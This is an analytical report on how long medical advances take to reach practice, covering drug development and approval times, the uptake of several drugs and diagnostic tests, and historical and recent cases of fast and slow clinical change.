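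Most steps are harder to sort. The 14 years between the main aneurysm trial and the first review include following patients and writing up the results. The 80.8 months of testing that DiMasi and colleagues report are an upper limit on the wait for biology, since they include recruitment and pauses between trials. Politics presumably took up most of the 19 years before Britain's first policy on passive smoking, as the evidence had already been reviewed.

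Hanney and colleagues would reserve the term "time lag" for delays that serve no purpose, and they found more of these delays in early research than in later stages. They add that some waits occur because researchers compete for money and regulators' time. Nobody can be sure in advance which project should go first, and moving one treatment up the queue may push another back.

### What faster analysis could shorten

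Faster analysis would help most with paperwork, which accounts for a minority of the delay. Suppose a drug takes 96.8 months (about 8.1 years) to reach approval, the average found by DiMasi and colleagues, and then waits 1.7 years for a guideline. Eliminating both the regulator's review and the guideline delay would cut the total by just under a third, from about 9.8 years to 6.7. The real saving would be smaller, because trial results often appear before approval and the two waits overlap.

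In the literature search for an update of the German guideline on oesophageal cancer, reviewers screened 3,008 publications and kept 81. Borchert and colleagues built software that looks for the few trials most likely to change a recommendation. When restricted to phase III trials, it returned 55 results for this guideline, of which 20 were relevant, and missed 15 other relevant trials. But it found six potentially relevant trials that the original search had missed because that search didn't include the drug's name. Software like this can help a committee decide when to meet, but it can't yet replace the full search.

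Speeding up regulatory review has had modest effects. Brown and colleagues estimate that priority review, which gives the FDA a shorter deadline, cuts review time by 103 days, but they found no significant effect on total development time. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports a median approval time of 6.0 months for cancer drugs, compared with 75.4 months of clinical testing.

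The FDA recently tried to go much further with a pilot scheme that promised reviews in one to two months. Peter Stein, a former head of its Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*). The agency awarded 22 vouchers under the scheme, but none since its commissioner left in May 2026. It has reportedly shelved the scheme, though the health department says the pilot continues (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The agency also has more than 1,000 unfilled jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), so reviewers' time is scarce.

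Changing what counts as enough evidence saves far more time. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company confirms the benefit later. Brown and colleagues associate this with 3.0 fewer years of development (confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5), while a typical drug takes 9.1 years. Some of the difference probably comes from the drugs themselves, since a drug with a dramatic early effect is more likely to qualify.

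Accelerated approval also gets drugs to patients sooner, but evidence of long-term benefit still comes later. The lung cancer drug osimertinib reached accelerated approval in November 2015, 32 months after it entered trials, and full approval in March 2017. The leukaemia drug blinatumomab took 31 months to go from accelerated to full approval.

Selecting patients better can also shorten testing. Cancer drugs developed for patients selected by a biological marker spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical testing, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs, while approval times were almost identical. A trial needs fewer patients to show an effect if more of them respond. Experience may help too. Vertex took its cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor from first trial to approval in 1,043 days, without accelerated approval, after three earlier drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000.

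The COVID-19 vaccines show how much the timeline can shrink when money and political will are not constraints. BioNTech and Pfizer first gave volunteers their vaccine in April 2020 and began the main trial in July. The FDA authorised emergency use on 11 December after a three-week review. The companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Researchers could also draw on years of earlier work on coronaviruses and messenger RNA.

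COVID-19 was also so common that a vaccine trial with more than 40,000 participants recorded its 170 cases in about four months. The FDA still wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the last dose, which more computing could not have shortened. The same measures would save much less time for a heart drug whose effect on deaths takes five years to appear.

AI might reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies succeeded in phase I over the most recent three-year window, a higher rate than at comparable companies without AI. That would matter a great deal if it held in later phases, since DiMasi and colleagues estimate that only about 12% of the drugs that enter trials win approval. But phase I mainly tests safety, and a drug that succeeds still has to go through the later trials. Development times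 across the industry lengthened in the same year.

Faster analysis does least to shorten delays caused by people. Better evidence reviews would not have fixed the NHS's decade-long shortage of therapists, and Britain adopted a policy on passive smoking 19 years after a review of the evidence.

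## How fast do approved drugs and diagnostic tests reach patients?

Some new drugs reach most eligible patients within about four years of their main trial, while others still reach fewer than half after a decade. The same drug can spread quickly in one country and slowly in another, mostly because of price, insurance rules and who has to prescribe it. Diagnostic tests have spread slowly, particularly in the United States, because a hospital has to change how it works before a new test is useful. The figures depend heavily on whether researchers count doctors, diagnosed patients or everyone with the disease.

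### Two drugs for heart failure

SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. Doctors first used them for diabetes, but later trials showed that they also reduce hospital admissions among people with heart failure, including those without diabetes. Results from DAPA-HF, the first large trial of these drugs devoted to heart failure, came out in 2019.

Kim, Ryan and Joseph (2026), in *Adoption and diffusion of SGLT2 inhibitors among cardiologists in medicare part D*, counted how many of roughly 23,000 to 24,000 US cardiologists prescribed SGLT2 inhibitors each year under Medicare's drug insurance, which mainly covers people over 65. The share rose from 4.5% in 2019 to 8.0% in 2020, 17.8% in 2021, 36.3% in 2022 and 56.1% in 2023. A logistic curve through the 2019 and 2023 shares gives 20% for 2021, close to the actual 17.8%, and a rise from 10% to 90% in about 5.3 years,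 which is faster than for the teenage booster vaccine.

But a doctor counts as an adopter after fairly few prescriptions. The median adopter had 43 claims in 2023. If each claim covers one month, that is enough to keep fewer than four patients on the drug for a year, and if each covers three months, about eleven. The share of patients taking an SGLT2 inhibitor was therefore probably well below 56%. (There is a smaller error in the other direction, because the public data omit doctors with very few claims.)

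Sweden did much better. In 2023, 83% of patients with weakly pumping hearts in the national heart failure registry were on an SGLT2 inhibitor, according to pharmacy records analyzed in *Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction in Sweden* (Lindberg, Uijl and colleagues, 2026). The registry covers only 59% of Swedish heart failure cases, and its patients are mostly treated by hospital specialists, so the national rate was presumably lower.

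Prescribing seems to depend heavily on the doctor's specialty. By 2023, 91.6% of US advanced heart failure specialists were prescribing the drugs, compared with 56.4% of general cardiologists. Kim and colleagues report that many cardiologists hesitate to give what they see as a diabetes drug to patients without diabetes. Cost and insurers' restrictions are also barriers. The average cost of a Medicare claim rose from $776 to $1,065 in four years. Sweden caps what a patient pays each year for subsidised prescriptions, so high prices are less of a deterrent there.

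Price can't be the whole explanation, because sacubitril-valsartan, another heart failure drug, spread slowly even in Sweden. It is a combination pill that replaces ACE inhibitors and similar older drugs. Its main trial appeared in 2014, and the FDA approved the drug in 2015. According to *Ten years real-world experience with sacubitril/valsartan in patients with heart failure*, only 4.2% of eligible US veterans had switched to it by 2017, and about 14% of eligible patients in a national prescription database had by 2019. In an American outpatient registry (*Characteristics and Treatments of Patients Enrolled in the CHAMP‐HF Registry*), 13% of patients were taking it. The Swedish figure rose from 8.3% in 2017 to 26.7% in 2021, and Lindberg and colleagues put it at 40% in 2023.

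Within one country's registry, SGLT2 inhibitors reached 83% four years after their heart failure trial, while sacubitril-valsartan reached 40% after nine. The most likely reason is that sacubitril-valsartan had to replace a cheap generic that patients were already taking and that worked fairly well. The doctor had to stop the generic, start the new pill at a low dose and raise the dose over several weeks. Nearly half of the US prescriptions up to 2019 were for the lowest dose. An SGLT2 inhibitor is one tablet a day at a fixed dose, added to whatever the patient already takes.

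### Hepatitis C antivirals: a quick start and an early plateau

If merit alone determined how fast drugs spread, the direct-acting antivirals for hepatitis C should have spread faster than anything else in this section. They cure more than 95% of patients with 8 to 12 weeks of pills, replacing a long course of interferon injections that had serious side effects. Sofosbuvir, the first of the modern ones, went on sale in the United States in December 2013 at $84,000 for a 12-week course.

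Uptake was quick at first. About 1.2 million Americans began treatment between 2014 and 2020, with a peak in 2015, according to *Vital Signs*. Australian doctors had been treating about 6,700 people a year with the older drugs. In March 2016 the government began subsidising the antivirals for nearly all infected adults, and treatments rose to 35,659 that year. They fell to 24,769 in 2017, according to *Australia needs to increase testing to achieve hepatitis C elimination*, and to about 5,500 by 2023. In Canada, treatments peaked at 19,155 in 2018 and fell to 10,155 in 2021, according to *National hepatitis B and C estimates for 2021*.

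Razavi, Waked and colleagues (2025), in *Number of people treated for hepatitis C virus infection in 2014-2023*, estimate that the antivirals reached 12.7 million people in ten years, or 21% of the 62 million infected at the start. The number of treatments fell while most infected people remained uncured, and Razavi and colleagues warn that this decline may reflect the diminishing returns of existing strategies.

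The American figures vary widely with the group counted:

- Among patients diagnosed at one Indiana health system, 8.8% had started treatment after one year and 15.0% after two (*Initial uptake, time to treatment, and real-world effectiveness of all-oral direct-acting antivirals*).
- Among 20,277 patients with private insurance, 65.2% had received treatment by 2020 (*Characteristics and Treatment Rate of Patients With Hepatitis C Virus Infection*).
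- Among about a million people with laboratory evidence of an initial infection, 34% had cleared the virus by the end of 2022 (*Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascade*). That includes people who recovered without treatment.

Insurance accounts for some of this. Many state Medicaid programmes, which insure Americans on low incomes, at first covered the drugs only for patients with advanced liver damage or set other conditions. *Changes in Use of Hepatitis C Direct-Acting Antivirals* compares states over time. States that had eased their rules had higher use in every quarter from 2015 to 2019. But use also rose in the restrictive states, and states that ease their rules early may also do more to get people treated in other ways.

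The other obstacle was that many infected people did not know they had the virus. In Australia, annual treatments roughly quadrupled after the antivirals arrived, while diagnostic tests for active infection rose by only 37%. Doctors cured the patients who had already been diagnosed and then ran short of people to treat.

Egypt shows how quickly treatment can spread when a government looks for patients. It bought the drugs cheaply, screened its population and treated 1.6 million people in a single year. Over ten years it treated 3.5 million, more than a quarter of all the people treated worldwide. Australia's figures for 2016 would have looked to a forecaster like the start of a very fast adoption curve, but they were closer to its peak.

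### GLP-1 drugs took 15 years to become an overnight success

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) are the usual example of fast adoption. They imitate a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar and reduces appetite. The FDA approved Wegovy in 2021. In Gallup's survey, 11% of US adults were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss in 2026, up from 3% in 2024 (Witters 2026, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*).

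The FDA approved the first GLP-1 drug, exenatide, in 2005 (*Harnessing GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Obesity Treatment*). Between 2010 and 2015, only 0.13% of the outpatient visits in *Trends in Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Agonist Use and BMI Among Obese Adults* involved a prescription for a GLP-1 drug. Among Americans with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, use rose from 1.7% in 2014 to 20.2% in 2022 (*Trends in Pharmacological Treatment of Patients With New Onset Type 2 Diabetes*). Twenty years after the first approval, in a November 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 45% of adults with diabetes said they were taking one.

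Newer GLP-1 drugs spread faster partly because they were better. Exenatide originally required two injections a day and produced modest weight loss, while semaglutide is a weekly injection with a much larger effect. The newer drugs also benefited from the older ones, because doctors knew how to use a GLP-1 drug and insurers had rules for paying for one. Tirzepatide, which came out in 2022, had already reached 8.1% of people with both diabetes and obesity in 2024, according to *Prescribing Trends of Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists* (Li, Varghese and colleagues, 2025), a study of US health records.

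Patient demand mattered more for GLP-1 drugs than for any heart drug. Patients can see the weight they lose on a GLP-1 drug, whereas the benefit of an SGLT2 inhibitor is often an avoided hospital stay. People were willing to go around the usual channels to get GLP-1 drugs. Of those who had ever used one, 17% got it from an online provider, and 27% had insurance but paid the full cost themselves. The list price averaged about $1,000 a month.

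Even so, insurance made a large difference. American insurers generally cover GLP-1 drugs for diabetes but often not for obesity alone, and until recently the law barred Medicare from covering drugs for weight loss. Li and colleagues found that in 2024 doctors prescribed GLP-1 drugs to 34.3% of people with both conditions but only 7.1% of people with obesity alone. Part of that gap presumably exists because diabetes is a further medical reason to prescribe them.

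The logistic curve also doesn't account for people who stop after adopting. In the KFF poll, 18% of adults had ever used a GLP-1 drug but only 12% were using one at the time, so about a third of those who had used one had stopped or were taking a break. Cost and side effects were the most common reasons.

### Did doctors copy each other or listen to the drug companies?

The classic study of how a drug spreads is *The Diffusion of an Innovation Among Physicians* (1957), by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. It tracked the adoption of tetracycline, an antibiotic that reached the market in late 1953, in four Midwestern towns. The sociologists sampled pharmacies' prescription records to find out when each doctor first prescribed it, and interviewed the doctors about whom they turned to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially. Of the 125 doctors in the main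 analysis, about half had prescribed tetracycline within roughly six months, and nearly nine in ten within 17 months.

Doctors whom many colleagues named adopted sooner than isolated ones. The isolated doctors' adoption curve roughly followed dS/dt = k(1 − S), in which a constant share of the remaining doctors adopts each month, as one would expect if each doctor hears about the drug separately, from an advertisement or a salesman. The well-connected doctors' curve was closer to the logistic one, in which each doctor who adopts makes the others more likely to. Coleman and colleagues concluded that the drug had spread from doctor to doctor, and the study became a standard reference for the idea that innovations are socially contagious.

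In 2001, Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the same data in *Medical Innovation Revisited*. They added data on how heavily drug companies advertised tetracycline in medical journals each month, which the original analysis lacked. Once they controlled for advertising, the evidence for contagion disappeared. A doctor's colleagues were adopting the drug during the same months in which companies advertised it most, so leaving advertising out of the analysis makes its effect look like the colleagues' influence.

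I think the reanalysis is right about tetracycline, but it doesn't follow that colleagues never matter.

Tetracycline resembled antibiotics that doctors already knew, so they had little to learn from each other about it. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (2011), by Raghuram Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Thomas Valente, later examined a drug for a chronic viral infection, where a wrong choice has worse consequences. It did find influence between colleagues after controlling for sales visits. Still, an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of imitation, because a marketing campaign that builds up and tails off can produce the same shape.

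### Why a test is slower than a pill

A new pill can reach patients through the existing system. The doctor types a different name, the pharmacy orders it and the insurer processes one more claim. A new test usually needs equipment, trained staff and a way for providers to get paid, and it helps the patient only if the result changes a decision. AI tools that read scans or records have much the same requirements.

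High-sensitivity troponin tests are a good example because they replace a test that every hospital already does. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and the newer tests detect much smaller amounts, so doctors can confirm or rule out a heart attack sooner. Hospitals in Europe, Canada and Australia have used them since 2010, but the FDA approved the first one only in 2017. According to MDedge, a medical news service, researchers led by Cian McCarthy followed 550 US hospitals and found that the share using the new test for at least 25% of patients in a quarter rose from 3.3% in early 2019 to 32.6% in the third quarter of 2021. With a threshold of 75% of patients, the 2021 share was 24.7%. *Introduction of High-Sensitivity Troponin Assay to Rural Tertiary Care Medical Center*, from June 2026, still cites the 2021 data as evidence of a slow rollout.

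Switching to high-sensitivity troponin tests is hard because they report results in different units and with different cut-offs, often separate ones for men and women. A number that used to be insignificant may now indicate a heart attack, so the laboratory has to agree on new rules with the emergency department and the cardiologists. *Recommendations for Institutions Transitioning to High-Sensitivity Troponin Testing*, by an expert panel (Januzzi, Mahler and colleagues), treats such difficulties as inevitable, and Mass General's *Hospitals Urged to Adopt High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin Assays* advises extensive education for every affected department well before the change. One large American health system converted 25 hospitals, two or three at a time, between October 2023 and May 2025.

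The new test's benefits are modest. In McCarthy's data, low-risk patients who got it went home after a median of 5.8 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for those who got the older test, and death rates were similar. Medicare mostly pays hospitals a fixed amount per admission, so a better blood test brings in little or no extra money. US hospitals also had little guidance, since the American guideline that strongly recommends these tests came out in October 2021, just after the data end.

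Hospitals can also switch quickly. *Temporal trends in concordance between ICD-coded and cardiac biomarker-classified hospitalisation rates* covers hospitals where the new test arrived in late 2013 and was used in about 97% of admissions for heart attack and unstable angina by 2016. These hospitals must have been outside the United States, where no such test was approved yet.

Low-dose CT screening for lung cancer has been slower still. In 2011, the National Lung Screening Trial found that yearly scans of heavy smokers cut deaths from lung cancer by about a fifth compared with chest X-rays. A US expert panel recommended the scans in 2013 and widened eligibility in 2021, as Henderson, Su and colleagues (2024) recount in *Prevalence of Lung Cancer Screening in the US, 2022*. Uptake among eligible adults was:

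- 12.8% in 2019, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Uptake Appropriateness of Computed Tomography for Lung Cancer Screening*
- 16.4% in 2022, according to *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*
- 24.5% in 2024, according to Burus, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *Lung Cancer Screening Prevalence and Changes in 2024*

Burus and colleagues estimate the gain since 2022 at 6.0 points, after adjusting for differences between the samples. At three points a year, screening would reach half of eligible people in about 2033, 22 years after the trial. Mammography took 21 years, by Khan and colleagues' count. The true screening rates may be lower, because the survey relies on people's memories and some probably report a scan they had for another reason.

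Finding eligible patients and talking to them about screening seems to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of scanners. Liu and colleagues found that only 20.9% of the people screened in 2019 met all the eligibility criteria, so hospitals were doing the scans, but often on the wrong people. Clinicians have to know how much each patient has smoked and when they quit, and then bring up screening. Only 12.3% of current and former smokers surveyed in 2017 had discussed lung screening with a clinician in the past year, and 9.4% of those surveyed in 2022 had (*Patient–clinician discussions on lung cancer screening in the United States*). Medicare also requires a counselling visit before the first scan, with its own billing code.

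Organised programmes have higher rates. Burus and colleagues report 39% among people with military-related insurance and 19% among those with private insurance. *User Testing of Information Materials* reports 52.6% of potentially eligible people in Britain, but British services invite people directly, so that rate may mostly measure how many accept an invitation.

The rapid molecular test for tuberculosis shows that a good test can change little even after clinics adopt it. In about two hours, it detects the bacterium's DNA and resistance to one of the main drugs used to treat the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed it in December 2010. WHO's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2025* estimates that 48% of newly diagnosed patients had a rapid test first in 2023, and 54% in 2024. Only about 8.3 million of the 10.7 million people who fell ill in 2024 were diagnosed, so the share of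 everyone who fell ill was about 42%.

In *Xpert MTB/RIF versus sputum microscopy as the initial diagnostic test for tuberculosis* (2015), Gavin Churchyard and colleagues compared South African clinics that used the new test with clinics that still used microscopes. They found no clear reduction in deaths with the new test. One likely reason is that doctors were already treating many patients based on symptoms, regardless of the microscopy result.

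### The added delay in poorer countries

Vaccine introduction dates show how much longer poorer countries wait. The United States introduced the pneumococcal conjugate vaccine, which protects infants against a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis, in 2000. The first low-income countries to introduce it, Rwanda and the Gambia, did so with international funding in 2009, nine years after the United States. India began in 2017, a delay of 17 years.

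That wait depends a lot on price and supply. Razavi and colleagues similarly conclude that lower prices did much to widen access to hepatitis C treatment in low- and middle-income countries. Egypt's programme shows that a poorer country can overtake richer ones when the price is low and the government is determined.

### Years to 10% and to 50%

The table shows the years from the start date to the first measurement of uptake above 10% or 50%. Where measurements are several years apart, it gives a range or an upper limit. A blank means uptake had not reached 50% at the latest measurement. The rows use different kinds of start date, so small differences between them mean little. Among the products with a blank, sacubitril-valsartan in Sweden came closest to 50%, at 40%.

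| Product and population | Start date | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline, doctors in four US towns | 1953 (launch) | under 1 | under 1 | Coleman and colleagues |
| HPV vaccine, one dose, US girls aged 13–17 | 2006 (licence) | 1 or less | 5 | Stokley and colleagues |
| SGLT2 inhibitors, US cardiologists prescribing them | 2019 (heart failure trial) | 2 | 4 | Kim and colleagues |
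| SGLT2 inhibitors, Swedish registry patients | 2019 (heart failure trial) | 4 or less | 4 or less | Lindberg and colleagues |
| Sacubitril-valsartan, Swedish registry patients | 2014 (trial) | 4–7 | | *Ten years real-world experience with sacubitril/valsartan in patients with heart failure* |
| Hepatitis C antivirals, privately insured US patients | 2013 (approval) | 7 or less | 7 or less | *Characteristics and Treatment Rate of Patients With Hepatitis C Virus Infection* |
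| Hepatitis C antivirals, infected people worldwide | 2013 (approval) | 10 or less | | Razavi and colleagues |
| GLP-1 drugs, newly diagnosed US diabetes patients | 2005 (approval) | 10–17 | | *Trends in Pharmacological Treatment of Patients With New Onset Type 2 Diabetes* |
| GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, all US adults | 2021 (Wegovy approval) | 4–5 | | Witters |
| High-sensitivity troponin, US hospitals | 2017 (approval) | 2–4 | | MDedge |
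| CT screening for lung cancer, eligible US adults | 2011 (trial) | 8 or less | | Liu and colleagues; Burus and colleagues |
| Rapid tuberculosis test, newly diagnosed patients worldwide | 2010 (WHO endorsement) | 13 or less | 14 | WHO |

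## Why do some clinical practices change within weeks and others over decades?

Clinical practice changes fastest when the treating doctor can make the change alone, using something the hospital already has, for a problem with no good treatment. It changes slowly when many people must alter a routine for a benefit none of them can see. Good evidence helps but explains less of the difference than one might expect.

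### Ether and hand washing

In 1843 the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that doctors were carrying childbed fever, an often fatal infection, from one mother to the next, and urged them to wash their hands. Four years later Ignaz Semmelweis made the staff of a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate among the clinic's mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Few modern drugs have an effect that large. Yet Balas and Boren note that Holmes's advice took decades to become universal practice, and they compare this delay to the slow uptake of eye exams for diabetics.

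Ether anaesthesia spread from Boston to London in two months. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon cut a tumour from the man's neck. A Boston journal published the news on 18 November, and a London dentist pulled a tooth under ether on 19 December. By 18 January 1847 surgeons in Paris were comparing their results at the Academy of Science, according to Jacobson's *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* (1896).

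Ether spread quickly after 1846 even though nobody could explain how it worked, so the lack of a germ theory can't fully account for the slow spread of hand washing. A surgeon who tried ether knew within minutes whether it had worked. An obstetrician who washed his hands couldn't tell whether doing so had saved a particular mother, because about nine in ten survived without it even in Vienna's bad years. Advice to wash his hands also implied that he had killed some of his earlier patients. Charles Meigs, a Philadelphia obstetrician, preferred to blame deaths from childbed fever on accident or Providence.

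Even ether spread unevenly. The first operation under ether that Jacobson could find in Philadelphia took place on 19 July 1847, seven months after London's. He blames the delay on Morton's patent. Morton had disguised the ether with scented oils, called it "letheon" and sold licences to use it, and a Philadelphia medical editor denounced it all as quackery. Doctors there also worried about safety. In *Philadelphia County Medical Society*, a report of an 1852 debate, one doctor recalled that he had until recently shared his colleagues' distrust of anaesthetics as a dangerous innovation. The Pennsylvania Hospital had still never used anaesthetics by then, according to *Discussion on Anæsthesia*, a reprint of the same debate.

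The usual account of ether's adoption also begins late. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, removed a tumour under ether in March 1842 but did not publish until 1849. Counting from his operation adds four and a half years to the adoption time. Surgeons who had adopted ether also did not give it to everyone. They thought women, white people and the rich were more sensitive to pain than men, Black people, Native Americans and the poor, and hospital records show that they acted on those beliefs, according to NYU's summary of *A Calculus of Suffering*, a history of the period.

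### Lemons and gallbladders

Scurvy, which killed sailors on long voyages, shows that a visible benefit is not always enough for a treatment to be adopted quickly. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sick sailors, two men to each. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly, one within about six days. Lind published the result in 1753, but the Royal Navy did not begin issuing lemon juice to the whole fleet until 1795.

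Part of the delay came from poor evidence. Lind's trial had only twelve men, and he recommended a boiled-down juice that had lost much of its vitamin C, so captains who tried it had reason to be disappointed. Fresh fruit was also expensive and spoiled at sea. A ship's surgeon who believed in lemons could not supply a fleet with them, and the Admiralty officials who could did not see the sailors recover. Once the Admiralty ordered lemon juice for the fleet, scurvy became rare within a few years.

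Keyhole gallbladder surgery, by contrast, spread quickly on thin evidence. Surgeons in the United States began removing gallbladders through small cuts, with a camera, in 1988. By about 1992 they were using this method for roughly four in five removals, before any large randomised trial had compared it with open surgery. Patients went home sooner with smaller scars, and many asked for the new method. Manufacturers helped to train surgeons, and hospitals freed up beds. Injuries to the bile duct became more common while surgeons were learning. Surgeons in Sheffield later compared the method carefully with open surgery through one small cut, and reported in 1996 that patients recovered about equally fast from both.

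### Dexamethasone

The best measurements of a fast change come from the COVID-19 pandemic. RECOVERY, a large British trial, tested several existing drugs at once. One was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. On 16 June 2020 the trial's investigators announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen, and British guidance changed the same day.

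*Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2022) tracked steroid use among patients on oxygen in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of them received a steroid. Trend lines fitted to the data on either side of the announcement show an immediate jump from 29% to 49%. Use then rose until October and stood at 75–80% in January 2021. These figures are probably a little high, because some patients took steroids for other conditions such as asthma.

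American doctors moved just as fast, before their national guideline changed. *Factors associated with the speed and scope of diffusion of COVID-19 therapeutics* (La, Fillmore and colleagues, 2022) reports that dexamethasone use in US veterans' hospitals was close to its peak the day after the British press release. The guideline had advised against steroids for most COVID-19 patients since 12 May, and this advice was not reversed until 25 June. The journal article, published on 17 July, made no visible difference. *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic*, which covers 22 other American hospitals, also found a rapid rise around the date of the preprint and none after the journal article.

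The drug lowered the death rate among hospital patients by 2.8 percentage points, preventing about one death for every 36 people treated, so no doctor could have seen the benefit in a single patient. Närhi and colleagues instead attribute the speed of adoption to the fact that between a fifth and a quarter of hospital patients were dying, no treatment had yet reduced deaths, the drug was familiar and simple to give, and the news was widely covered.

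Some patients still did not receive steroids. Among people with moderate or severe disease, 87.5% of those under 50 received one, compared with 70.3% of those aged 80 or over and 54.2% of pregnant women. Doctors may have had good reasons in some cases, since steroids can cause confusion in older patients and the early advice on pregnancy kept changing.

### Six surgical trials in England

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the scandals and the triumphs. In *Surgical implementation gap*, Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022) started from trials instead. They searched 655 reports from a British public research programme for surgical trials with a clear practical message, excluded three they had already studied, and tracked the other six in English hospital records from 2001 to 2020. They then interviewed 25 people, including trial investigators, surgeons and general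 practitioners, about what had happened.

| Trial's message | What hospitals did |
|---|---|
| After a stroke, feed through the nose instead of through a tube into the stomach wall | Stomach tubes began to decline in 2013, eight years after the trial |
| Repair aortic aneurysms with a stent instead of open surgery | Stent use rose, levelled off, then fell after 2016 |
| Resurface the kneecap during a knee replacement | Use rose slowly, starting before the results |
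| Operate for acid reflux instead of continuing drugs | Operations declined from 2008 |
| Operate on varicose veins instead of managing them without surgery | Traditional surgery fell from about 95% to 10% of procedures |
| Treat varicose veins with a laser | A rival heat treatment, using radio waves, became dominant |

Practice moved in the trial's direction in the first three cases but not in the last three, which matches the old estimate that hospitals implement about half of such findings. One of the failures was in varicose veins, where a Danish trial in 2011 favoured the radio-wave treatment, which neither British trial had tested, so most patients got something at least as good as what the British trials recommended. In another, general practitioners sent fewer reflux patients to surgeons because drugs controlled the symptoms and were, as one of them put it, "relatively cheap as chips".

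Feeding tubes were adopted slowly because stroke patients tended to pull the nasal tube out and nurses considered it unethical to restrain them. Staff grew more confident after a 2007 study supported some forms of restraint, and national stroke guidelines followed in 2008.

Schmidtke and colleagues conclude that clinicians in English surgery no longer systematically ignore evidence, but weigh each trial against the other evidence they have and can reasonably decide not to follow it. The varicose vein cases support this well, because the rival trial can be identified and dated. The reflux case supports it less well. Local health managers doubted the trial's cost calculations, and general practitioners doubted that the health service could handle more referrals, but neither doubt concerns whether surgery works. People can also find a respectable reason for almost any outcome afterwards, and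 the interviewees included the trials' investigators and people those investigators had recommended.

The timing is also not always as neat as the interviews suggest. Schmidtke and colleagues link the slower growth in stent repairs to an eight-year follow-up published in 2010, which found no difference in deaths, but their analysis dates the slowdown to 2008, two years before that study came out.

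The kneecap trial shows how payment can distort the record. In the national joint registry, resurfacing rose only gently, from 33% in 2007 to 39% in 2019. Hospital data show a steep rise from 2015, but hospitals received extra money for recording the procedure from 2013/14 to 2017/18.

### What separates fast changes from slow ones

Five features could explain the difference: whether the benefit is visible in a single patient, whether the change can be made without reorganising anyone's work, whether one person can decide to adopt it, whether payment favours it, and whether the problem is urgent. The table rates the main cases on each feature, based on rough judgement.

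| Practice | Time to spread | Visible in one patient | No reorganisation | One decision-maker | Payment favours it | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | Days to months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ether in Boston and London | Weeks to first use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | About 4 years | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nasal feeding after stroke | 8 years or more | No | No | No | Unclear | Partly |
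| Lemon juice in the Royal Navy | About 40 years | Yes | No | Yes, but far away | No | Yes |
| Hand washing | Decades | No | No | No | Neutral | Not to most doctors |

In all three fast cases, the person treating the patient also made the decision. Every other feature is missing or doubtful in at least one of them. But many explanations can fit six cases with five features, and these cases were chosen because their speeds differed so much. Comparisons that hold more things constant are better evidence.

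In the spring of 2020, many doctors treated COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. La and colleagues found that, at the peak in March, 81.5% of veterans in intensive care received it, compared with 53.9% of other severely ill inpatients, 34.5% of inpatients with milder illness and 1.3% of outpatients. The drug and the evidence were the same for all four groups, so urgency probably accounts for much of the difference.

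Another comparison suggests that a good existing treatment slows adoption of the next one. Baricitinib, like dexamethasone, calms the immune system, and every trial of it in COVID-19 found a benefit. La and colleagues consider the evidence for it stronger than for dexamethasone. Yet its use in intensive care peaked at 31.5% of patients in the same hospitals where dexamethasone reached 96.0%. Being the first available treatment of its kind mattered most, in their view, for how quickly and widely a drug was adopted. But hospitals also had other reasons to be cautious about baricitinib. It was less familiar, the first large trial had not combined it with dexamethasone, and the trial that found it safer than dexamethasone appeared only in May 2022, after the study's data ended.

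The standard list of such factors comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. *Organization-wide adoption of computerized provider order entry systems* defines his five attributes of an innovation: relative advantage (is it better than what it replaces?), compatibility (does it fit users' values and needs?), complexity (is it hard to understand and use?), trialability (can people try it out?) and observability (can others see the results?). According to *The transcatheter aortic valve implementation (TAVI)*, these attributes account for 49 to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. That range is somewhat suspect, because the attributes are users' own perceptions, and people who have adopted something tend to describe it favourably.

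The medical cases best support relative advantage and complexity as explanations for the speed of adoption. Baricitinib had to improve on a treatment that already worked, and dexamethasone took one line on a prescription. Compatibility also matters, as the nurses' objection to restraints shows. Support for observability is mixed, because dexamethasone spread quickly and lemon juice spread slowly. Trialability doesn't distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones well, since any obstetrician could have tried washing his hands.

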